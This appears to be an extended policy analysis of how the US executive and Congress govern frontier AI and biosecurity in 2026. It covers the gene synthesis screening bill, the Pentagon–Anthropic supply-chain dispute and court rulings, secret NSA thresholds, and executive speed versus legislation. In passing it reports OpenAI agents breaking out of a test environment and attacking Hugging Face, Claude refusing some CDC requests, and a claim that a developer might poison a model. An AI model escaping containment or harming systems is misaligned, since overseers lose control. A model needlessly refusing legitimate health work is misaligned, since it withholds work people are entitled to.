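Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have proposed making gene synthesis screening compulsory. Their Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026, would direct the commerce secretary to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. It would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers and provide for audits and tests of whether suppliers catch dangerous orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Fines would reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens* (Fleetwood, 2026).

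The bill would also have NIST run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), officials would have to review existing federal powers over biosecurity, plan how to fill the gaps, and start carrying out the plan as far as current law allows. The review could also help AI policy, since nobody has fully worked out what each agency may do about a model that helps with pathogens.

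The bill has unusually wide support. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of DNA companies in an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI developers have an interest in a rule that puts part of the burden on another industry, and established DNA suppliers would welcome one that raises costs for cheaper rivals. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulation, among the risks. But the suppliers would be paying for the screening themselves, so their support is still some evidence in the bill's favor.

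The bill has support but hasn't become law. Panjabi wrote in October 2026 that it had not moved since January. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. NTI wants them to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the new Congress. The combined law would cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as suppliers. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years.

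California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar duties in that state. Gammack would prefer a national law because customers could easily avoid one state's rules by ordering from a provider in another. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025.

### The Belfer Center and RAND reports

Two long reports from August 2026 treat screening as one part of a wider programme. One is *Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) for Harvard's Belfer Center. Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser. The report's recommendations on prevention cover AI models, biological data, specialised biological AI tools, DNA screening and laboratories. Others cover detecting an outbreak, tracing who caused it, responding and recovering. The appendices examine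 legislative proposals and the Defense Production Act, so the group takes both legislation and executive action seriously.

RAND's report concentrates on attacks at least ten times as deadly as Covid-19. It proposes nine measures because someone could get past any one of them. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) groups them by purpose: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse early and deterring attackers. Guerra suggests tiered access to biological data, with the most sensitive sets open to legitimate scientists but not to the public. In an interview published by RAND (2026), she describes three ways AI could add to the danger: it could help someone acquire a weapon, get around controls on materials, or design something that doesn't exist in nature.

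The legal limits on executive power suggest roughly this division of the work.

| Area | What the executive could do alone | What needs Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Biological data and design tools | Attach access conditions to data and tools that federal grants pay for | Restrict data and tools that private groups develop and publish |
| AI models | Test models with developers' consent and set terms for models it buys | Compulsory testing before release; new federal rules on liability |
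| DNA screening and laboratories | Set funding conditions, write standards and test screening software | Duties on all suppliers and on private laboratories working with unlisted agents |
| Detection and attribution | Coordinate existing health and intelligence work | Lasting money for a national monitoring system |
| Response and resilience | Run exercises and sign contracts within current budgets | Long-term funding for vaccines and spare manufacturing capacity |

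The executive can begin to address every row of the table. It has the most power over work it already funds, including much academic biology. Guerra worries less about drug companies' proprietary data, which is already restricted, than about open data and tools, including those from universities. Grant conditions could cover many of these without a new law, but they couldn't cover a private group that releases a powerful design tool for anyone to download.

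Funding also limits what executive policy can do. Jeff Coller, a professor of RNA biology at Johns Hopkins, wants a permanent version of Operation Warp Speed, the crash programme that produced Covid vaccines in 2020. It would keep factories ready and practise every year on a hypothetical virus. He supports the Cotton–Klobuchar bill but notes that a single screening failure could allow an attack. The vaccine programme might sit unused for decades, and he argues that only a statute would keep it going through several presidencies.

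### Does science change too fast for a statute?

The traditional case for flexible policy is that biology changes faster than law. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology when commercial gene synthesis was newer, argues that regulations are slow to make and hard to adapt. It favours voluntary guidelines and industry practice, with government policies to encourage good behaviour. AI strengthens this argument because most screening compares orders with known threats, and AI can help people design sequences that look less and less like anything in nature. If Congress had written a fixed list of dangerous sequences into law in 2010, suppliers might still be spending money on checks that miss newer threats.

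The July 2026 policy on research funding shows the advantage of flexibility. According to Wain-Hobson, a footnote extends its ban to creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Scientists had warned about these organisms in *Science* in December 2024, and the policy covered them about 19 months later without a vote in Congress.

But a statute can leave the list to officials. Congress left the select agent list to the health and agriculture departments, and when the health department added the Covid hybrids in 2021, its rule took effect immediately. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would let the commerce secretary decide which sequences it covers. ARI, a group that favours AI safeguards, asks Congress in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) to write both the duty to screen and a process for updating it into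 law. Suppliers could then invest in screening without worrying that the next administration would drop the requirement, and officials could still change the technical rules as the science advanced.

Executive policy has also been slower to adapt than its advocates assume. Trump could replace Biden's framework without asking Congress, but his officials took 18 months to write the new one. During that time, a stricter standard was approaching, and suppliers lacked the guidance they needed. A statute would have kept a basic duty to screen in force while officials worked on the scientific questions, though it would not have made those questions easier.

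However, an administration can still neglect a statute. Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022, but the White House shut it, then reopened it after an Ebola outbreak. A screening law could be neglected in a similar way if NIST had no money to test suppliers or the Commerce Department never imposed a fine. The supplier in the example would still have a legal duty to screen, and a later administration could start enforcing it without writing the rules again.

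## Who holds the executive to account?

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets courts order an agency to take a step that a statute specifically requires and the agency has failed to take. Nobody could have used the APA to make the White House finish its DNA screening policy, which arrived 15 months late, because that deadline came from an executive order rather than a statute.

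The executive can also fail by acting too harshly, or against the wrong company. Four tests help to judge how accountable officials are for both kinds of failure:

- People can know the rule in advance.
- Officials give reasons for their decisions.
- An independent body can review those decisions.
- Someone answers for failure, including failure to act.

The table applies the tests to the main kinds of executive action on AI, with an ordinary agency rule for comparison.

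| Action | Known in advance? | Reasons? | Independent review? | Who answers for inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | In outline | Companies owe the public none | Only by auditors the companies hire | Nobody, in law |
| Classified benchmark | No | Perhaps privately, to the developer | Only by people with security clearance | The NSA's director, to the president |
| Export-control letter to one company | No | None required in public | Narrow court review | The commerce secretary, to the president |
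| Excluding a contractor as a supply-chain risk | Partly, from the statute | In writing, to the company and Congress | Yes, by a court | The defence secretary, to the president |
| Rule made by notice and comment | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a court | The agency, in court, if a statute requires the rule |

### Who can complain about a broken promise?

Suppose one of the six companies that signed the White House accord has no external auditor by 31 December 2026. The government can't sue, because the accord isn't an enforceable contract. Neither can a citizen who thinks the missing audit makes a biological attack more likely. The FTC could bring a case if the company had falsely claimed to have an auditor, and shareholders could sue if the claim had misled them. But a company that openly said it had changed its mind would be fairly safe from both kinds of case.

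The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the president's AI task force, and the president can now dismiss him at will. Courts generally let agencies decide whom to pursue, so an outsider couldn't force the commission to act. Under the reported terms of the accord, only the companies make promises, so officials would break no commitment if they never checked whether the audits happen.

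### Can anyone check a secret threshold?

Under the June order, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are covered. In *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), an essay in The Blaze, the engineer Stephen Pimentel accepts that the agencies may be competent and act in good faith, but objects that they make the decisive judgments where the public can't see them. He cites the Atlantic Council think tank's criticism that secret criteria and broad discretion together leave a serious gap in accountability. He also points out that the rural hospitals and community banks the order is meant to help have no staff cleared to read classified findings, so they must rely on whatever officials pass on.

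Officials might set the threshold for review so high that a dangerous model escapes it, forget to update it as models improve, or lower it for a company the president dislikes. Outsiders could miss any of these problems because the threshold would look much like one that works.

The risk that publication would help attackers is a strong reason to hide the test questions but a weaker reason to hide the standard, since a school can publish an exam's pass mark while keeping the questions secret. It is hardly a reason to hide how many models the NSA has assessed, how many it found to be covered and how long the reviews took.

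People with clearance could check the classified parts on the public's behalf. The intelligence committees in Congress can ask for briefings, and the NSA has an inspector general, an internal watchdog. Congress went further for secret surveillance in 1978 by creating a special court to approve it. That court usually hears only the government's side, which weakens it as a check, but a reviewer of model thresholds could also hear from the developer. The public still wouldn't know whether a threshold was right, but officials would find it harder to adjust it to favor one company.

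### What can a company do about an order aimed at it alone?

When an agency makes a rule by notice and comment, a court can later examine its answers to objections. Under most statutes, an order to an individual company doesn't go through public comment, but the company can usually ask a court to set it aside under the APA. The judge then checks the agency's own records to see whether the evidence supports the agency's explanation, whether the agency ignored something important and whether it followed the required procedure.

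Congress removed most of these protections from export control. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the APA, including the parts on notice and comment and on court review. The main exception is for civil penalties, which the Commerce Department can impose only after a hearing. A company that obeys a letter like the one Anthropic received in June therefore gets fewer procedural protections than one that defies it and faces a fine. Few companies would defy such a letter, because wilful violations are also crimes.

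A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, for example by punishing it for what it said or by taking away its business without a fair hearing. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as blocking constitutional claims unless Congress plainly says so. A company can also argue that officials acted wholly outside their legal powers, but it must show much more than a debatable reading of the statute. It also has to sue while the order is in force, and the Fable 5 order lasted less than three weeks.

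### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over military contracts produced the fullest public record of how officials treated an AI company that refused them. The facts below, which are mostly undisputed, come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

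That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The act might let a president demand safety tests, but on Hegseth's reading it could also let a president remove a developer's safeguards.

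Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, justified the designation in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, had asked for a role in approving operations, and had become increasingly hostile in the press. Thayer (2026) makes a more careful case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a military that depends on a model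 needs to know that the supplier won't keep control over lawful uses.

Anthropic said that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and that officials were punishing it for its public views. The government did not rebut the technical point. It stopped relying on the argument that Anthropic had live access to the model, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version.

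Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a proper chance to respond. She also held that the designation went beyond a 2010 statute aimed at sabotage by an adversary, and that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure and had given implausible reasons. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the determination, saying of their contract talks, "I think we are very close here." Lin blocked the measures permanently but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

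The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

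The 2018 statute covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, held that this definition doesn't require a bad motive, and accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

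The rulings differ partly because they involved different statutes, but the courts also disagreed about motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit saw no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. The timing gives this some support, because Hegseth threatened the designation before Amodei's public refusal, though Amodei had already been criticising the Pentagon's position for weeks. But a failed negotiation doesn't explain why contractors had to stop using Anthropic for unrelated civilian work. It seems most likely to me that the refusal triggered the penalty and that anger at the criticism made it much larger.

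On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of wide importance. Such petitions usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies may still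 buy it.

The ruling could affect safeguards that have nothing to do with weapons. Both courts considered the commercial version of Claude's refusal of some CDC requests in 2025, which Anthropic then worked to fix. A safeguard against helping with pathogens could easily cause such refusals at a health agency. If the power to restrict a model is enough to make its developer a supply-chain risk, every developer with such a safeguard qualifies, and an official can choose which of them to designate.

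Anthropic would also have had a weaker case against the June export-control letter. Lin's findings about the statute, the procedure and the Pentagon's reasons all rested on the APA, and section 4821 would have blocked most APA claims against the letter. The company would have had to rely mainly on its constitutional claims.

### What can Congress do without an AI law?

Any member of Congress can write to a cabinet secretary, as four House members did about the June letter, but the secretary can ignore them. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. The majority party normally controls these powers, so Democrats will be able to use them in both houses from January 2027.

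A subpoena to an official can take a long time to enforce. If the official refuses to comply, Congress can refer the matter to the Justice Department, whose leaders work for the president, or it can go to court. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021. At the current pace of AI development, most of the evidence would be obsolete after a two-year wait.

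A subpoena to a company may work better, because a company can't ordinarily invoke the president's privilege to keep advice confidential. A committee considering a bill on self-improving AI could ask Anthropic for the evidence the company had METR remove from the public assessment of the company's research speed. The committee would need to keep the material secret and have staff who could understand it.

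Congress also controls federal spending. It can refuse to fund a task force or bar an agency from spending on a particular programme. Spending bills are statutes too, so the president can veto them, but he needs most of them to pass. This power works better for stopping an agency than for making it do careful work. If Congress wanted CAISI to test more models, it would have to provide money.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could examine whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently. It belongs to the legislative branch, and the president can't dismiss its head. But it can only make recommendations, and agencies sometimes resist giving it classified material. Inspectors general within the agencies are closer to the agencies' work but easier to remove, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

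Some statutes provide for oversight by requiring officials to notify Congress. The 2010 supply-chain statute required Hegseth to explain his decision to several committees. He sent letters, but they did not describe what less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered. A court eventually counted that omission among several procedural errors. Without Anthropic's lawsuit, the committees would have had to notice the omission and press him about it themselves.

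### Can Congress create an independent AI regulator?

Congress used to protect some regulators from the president by limiting his power to dismiss their leaders. Under the Federal Trade Commission's statute, for example, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, as the National Constitution Center explains. The Supreme Court accepted that arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway, and she sued.

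The Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, overturning the 1935 decision. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts based the ruling on the part of the Constitution that gives executive power to the president. He reasoned that officials answer to the president only if the president can remove them, and that the president answers to the people. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling gives presidents "a power unknown even to the English Crown against which the Founders revolted", as quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*.

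Some bodies fall outside the rule. Roberts gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Texas Standard reports that the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in her job while her case continues.

Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* reads the decision as covering any multi-member agency that exercises executive power. An AI commission that could fine developers or halt a training run would almost certainly be such an agency. Congress could give its members fixed terms, but the president could still dismiss a member who halted a model he wanted. Members of a body that only tested models and published the results might be easier to protect from dismissal, since the body would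 compel nobody, but the Court has not decided that. In Britain, Parliament can protect officials by statute, so it could protect those running the separate regulator that the Commons business committee wants.

The ruling may change less in practice than in law. The law firm Weil notes that the White House already had considerable influence over the FTC, and that the old protection mainly gave commissioners from the other party a voice. That voice could be valuable for AI, because a dissenting commissioner with access to classified results can warn Congress when a threshold looks wrong. Congress can replace some of this protection by giving the regulator duties that a court can enforce, such as reviewing each model by a deadline and publishing its reasons, and by creating a right to sue when the regulator does nothing.

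### Does discretion over AI concentrate power in the president?

The argument that it does runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will give great economic and military power to whoever decides which models people may build and use.
2. Without an AI statute, officials whom the president can dismiss make many of the government's decisions about this.
3. They often make those decisions without a published rule, public reasons or full court review, so outsiders can't easily tell protection from favouritism.
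4. AI companies need contracts, licences and goodwill from the government, so they often give way even when the law may be on their side.
5. The president can therefore steer AI for his own ends, including against the people and institutions that would otherwise restrain him.

Whether the first premise is true depends on how capable the models become, but both recent administrations have acted as if it were at least plausible. The June order and the export-control letter support the second and third premises. The evidence for the fourth is mixed. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of the June letter and never challenged it in court. But it had refused the Pentagon four months earlier, sued twice and kept both restrictions.

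The last step is the most speculative, and Anthropic's two restrictions point to a reason it might be true. Spying on a whole population used to take many people, some of whom might refuse or talk to the press. A government would need far fewer people if it had a model that carried out any order its lawyers called lawful. Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in an essay the month before the designation.

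Hegseth answered that the restrictions would hand military decisions to "unelected tech executives". He was right that power doesn't disappear when the president lacks it. If a handful of chief executives decide what the most capable models may do, voters can't remove them either. But a company that declines to supply something has less power than one that can override an order, and the Pentagon could have bought another model.

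Defenders of executive discretion also point to elections and courts. The president's party lost both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and Lin had temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic by late March, within about a month of Trump's announcement. Both constrain the executive, but they are weakest when it acts in secret. Voters can't punish a president for a threshold they have never seen, and a second-term president won't face them again. Courts act only when someone sues, and the June letter ended before any judge had publicly ruled on whether it was lawful.

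Another reply is that a statute could delegate just as much power. Congress wrote the broad phrase that let the D.C. Circuit uphold Anthropic's designation, and it exempted export control from most court review. If an AI statute let the commerce secretary stop any model he considered unsafe, and exempted those decisions from most court review too, the president would have more power than he has now and a much stronger legal claim to it.

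## Is executive action faster and better informed than legislation?

Defenders of the president's discretion over AI argue that the executive acts faster than Congress, that its agencies know more, that it can change its rules as the technology changes, and that Congress is too divided to pass anything better.

Senior officials have made parts of this case. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that on the day of the September accord, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's work "hand-in-hand" with industry. The Lexington Institute's *How the Quiet Signing of New White House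 Exec Order* quotes Bessent calling the AI laboratories "excellent partners".

Outside government, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute writes in Townhall that the accord "beats years of rulemaking" by slow agencies. Some technology vendors are more guarded. Bill Wright of Everpure, a data storage company, likes the accord's structure because it resembles how companies already manage financial risk. But he says in MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that auditors will need records of how a model was trained and what it did after release.

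The policy leaves the companies to check themselves, which requires more trust in them than Vance seems to have. Two weeks before the accord, he called their requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to ANI's *US Vice President JD Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*.

### Who is faster?

The argument from speed has three premises:

1. AI abilities change within months, so a measure that arrives a year late may miss the danger.
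2. The executive can act in days or weeks, while Congress usually needs years.
3. A rough measure in time protects people better than a careful one that comes too late.

The table gives the date a government announced or passed each measure and the date a company first had to comply with it.

| Measure | Starting point | Announced or passed | First binding duty on a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Anthropic announces Mythos, April 2026 | 2 June 2026, less than nine weeks later | None; the review is voluntary |
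| White House Accord | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | 29 September 2026, 11 weeks later | None; the first agreed deadline is 31 December 2026 |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | Fable 5 launches, 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026, three days later | The same day |
| EU AI Act | European Commission proposal, April 2021 | In force August 2024, after three years and three months | August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines possible from August 2026 |
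| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | 29 September 2025, under nine months later | 1 January 2026, within a year |
| Families First Coronavirus Response Act | Bill introduced, 11 March 2020 | 18 March 2020, one week later | 1 April 2020, three weeks after introduction |

The comparison is rough because it times executive measures from an alarming event but statutes from a bill, which usually follows much earlier work. California's governor, for example, had already vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024. The European law also isn't fully in operation yet. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* gave August 2026 as the expected date for full enforcement, but the National Law Review reported that in July the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

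The executive clearly announces things faster. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House expected an agreement on Mythos within weeks, and the order still came in June even though Trump cancelled the first signing. But the administration caused part of the hurry itself. Axios points out that it had spent its first year dismantling Biden's safety measures.

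But the order and the accord bound nobody. A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, examines the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers of controls. They use "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set standards. CFIUS lawyers would strike "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The dates agreed in December make the accord easier to check, but they add no penalty.

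Officials can also make demands of companies that sound binding but aren't. The Super Intelligence Force first met 11 days after Trump announced it, and told AI laboratories to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the force has no power to punish such a failure.

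The executive bound companies quickly when it used a power that a legislature had already given it. The export-control letter took effect within hours under a 2018 statute. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act and called for the first reports from developers within 90 days. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, bank regulators also began acting on AI-driven cyberattacks months before the accord, and the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves. Supervisors could set that deadline because they already had legal authority over the banks.

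So the executive is faster mainly when it already has a suitable statute, which is a reason for Congress to pass one before an emergency. Two proposals in Congress would provide the necessary powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use in the face of "an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring describe it. The draft SAFE AI Act would make a similar power available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, there would be a gap for executive action to fill before those measures took effect.

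### Can Congress hurry?

Congress can legislate quickly when most of its members want to. The Families First act of March 2020 made private employers with fewer than 500 workers provide paid leave to staff affected by Covid-19. The House passed it three days after its introduction, the Senate approved it by 90 votes to 8, and employers had to start providing leave two weeks after Trump signed it. He signed the CARES Act, which provided about $2 trillion in relief, nine days after signing Families First. In Britain, Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, giving ministers broad powers over public gatherings and infected people.

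These laws show that passing a law doesn't have to take years. But the conditions were unusual. Hospitals were filling up, everyone could see the danger, and the US government repaid employers for the leave through tax credits, so few had a strong reason to resist. An AI law would impose costs on rich companies to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened.

A closer comparison is the 2024 statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. It became law about seven weeks after it was introduced, with no visible disaster to prompt it, though it gave the company nine months before the ban took effect. But members of both parties saw TikTok as a foreign threat, and they are less united about American AI companies.

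If Congress acts only after a visible disaster, its speed offers little protection against the two gravest AI risks, self-improving AI and bioterrorism. The best argument that the executive is faster is that it can act earlier, in response to a warning. It did so in June 2026, after Mythos had alarmed officials before anyone had used it in a major attack.

### Do agencies know things that legislators don't?

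The argument from expertise is that officials should decide which models are dangerous, because judging whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen requires specialists and some of the relevant facts are secret. Agencies employ such specialists and can give them security clearances. Most legislators lack both the training and the time, and an open debate about what a model can do might give attackers ideas.

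Executive agencies are generally better placed than Congress to judge a particular model. CAISI could not run its classified tests in a public hearing, and 535 members of Congress could not usefully vote on a benchmark result. But this is a poor objection to a statute, because Congress can leave those judgments to an agency and keep the test questions secret. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to decide whether a new medicine is safe, and companies submit trade secrets in the process. The bills now before Congress take the same approach. The three that Hashim and colleagues compare would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would ask legislators to evaluate a model.

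Congress does have to know enough to write a sensible delegation and check how officials use it. It once had its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. In November, a bipartisan group in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to investigate serious AI incidents and explain them to the rest of Congress. This is useful, but much less so than a permanent technical staff.

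A harder problem for the argument is that the executive may not act on expert knowledge. Trump cancelled the May signing after David Sacks telephoned him. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced models, made similar calls. Agencies had worked on the order for weeks, but a few people who held no public office and had a large stake in the result stopped it in a day.

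It is less clear how much those calls changed. The Next Web describes the 90-day review in the May draft as compulsory, but Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* says it was voluntary too, which fits better with Pompilio's comparison of the two texts. Built In adds that industry wanted closer to two weeks, so the final 30 days look more like a compromise between officials and companies than a judgment about how long the tests take.

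The government also gets much of its knowledge from the companies. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) relays a report that Washington increasingly depends on private firms to assess and control powerful systems. The accord adds to that dependence because the auditors will report to company boards. Agencies would be better informed if they had a legal right to demand access, which they need Congress to grant.

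### Do fixed definitions go out of date?

A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers, and the definition may become outdated. Biden's order and the AI Diffusion Rule both used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Officials like this measure because a company can estimate it before training begins. But the amount of computing is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is, and the relation between the two changes.

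Suppose that each year researchers find ways to reach the same level of ability with a third of the computing. If training a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations when officials write a rule with that threshold, training an equally dangerous one will take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year later and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three years, which is less than 4% of the threshold. A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computing.

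The threshold can also come to cover too many models. If companies increase the size of their ordinary training runs fourfold each year, a type of product that starts at a tenth of the threshold will cross it in under two years. The rule would then cover more and more routine products while missing efficient models that are dangerous.

Supporters of executive action conclude that officials should be able to change the rules without waiting for Congress. The June order fits this argument well because it contains no computing threshold, and the NSA's director can presumably revise the benchmark whenever models improve. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes Trump's promise in the order that his administration would keep working closely with industry "as these capabilities evolve."

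A statute can also allow for change if its drafters plan for it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, but it lets the European Commission change that figure and designate models below it. The European Parliament and the member states can object to a new figure. Under California's less flexible SB 53, a state department recommends updates to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to enact them. Fixed definitions are therefore partly a choice by legislators to keep control.

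Executive policy can be rigid too. The June order defines a covered model by its hacking ability alone. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. That incident also involved a company losing control of its systems, which Trump addressed through a separate accord instead of widening the order. The government was also more than a year late in replacing its DNA screening policy, though it didn't need Congress's permission.

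A president can loosen a rule as quickly as he can update it, and flexible policy doesn't always follow the evidence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that in June the White House wanted the government to scrutinise new models, but by September it had moved towards corporate self-policing, even though concern about safety was still rising.

The president also can't change a definition that Congress has written. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that Trump's order renaming AI left the definition in a 2020 statute untouched. This limit will irritate officials who want to update the law, but it also stops them from using a new definition to release a company from its legal duties.

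Executive action still has an advantage for technical details that need to change within weeks, because an agency usually needs months to update a threshold by notice and comment. Congress could reduce the delay by letting the agency make temporary changes immediately and take comments afterwards. The basic duty to report or submit to tests doesn't need to change as often.

### Is a weak agreement better than no law?

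The argument from deadlock doesn't depend on the executive being wiser than Congress. It goes like this:

1. Congress is unlikely to pass a strong AI statute soon.
2. A voluntary agreement that companies accept now will reduce the risk at least a little.
3. Making the agreement does not make a later statute less likely.
4. So the government should take the agreement and keep working on the statute.

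The evidence for the first premise was strong before the accord. On 10 September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a report that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. Six days later, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) judged the chance of a law before the midterms essentially gone. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that same month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

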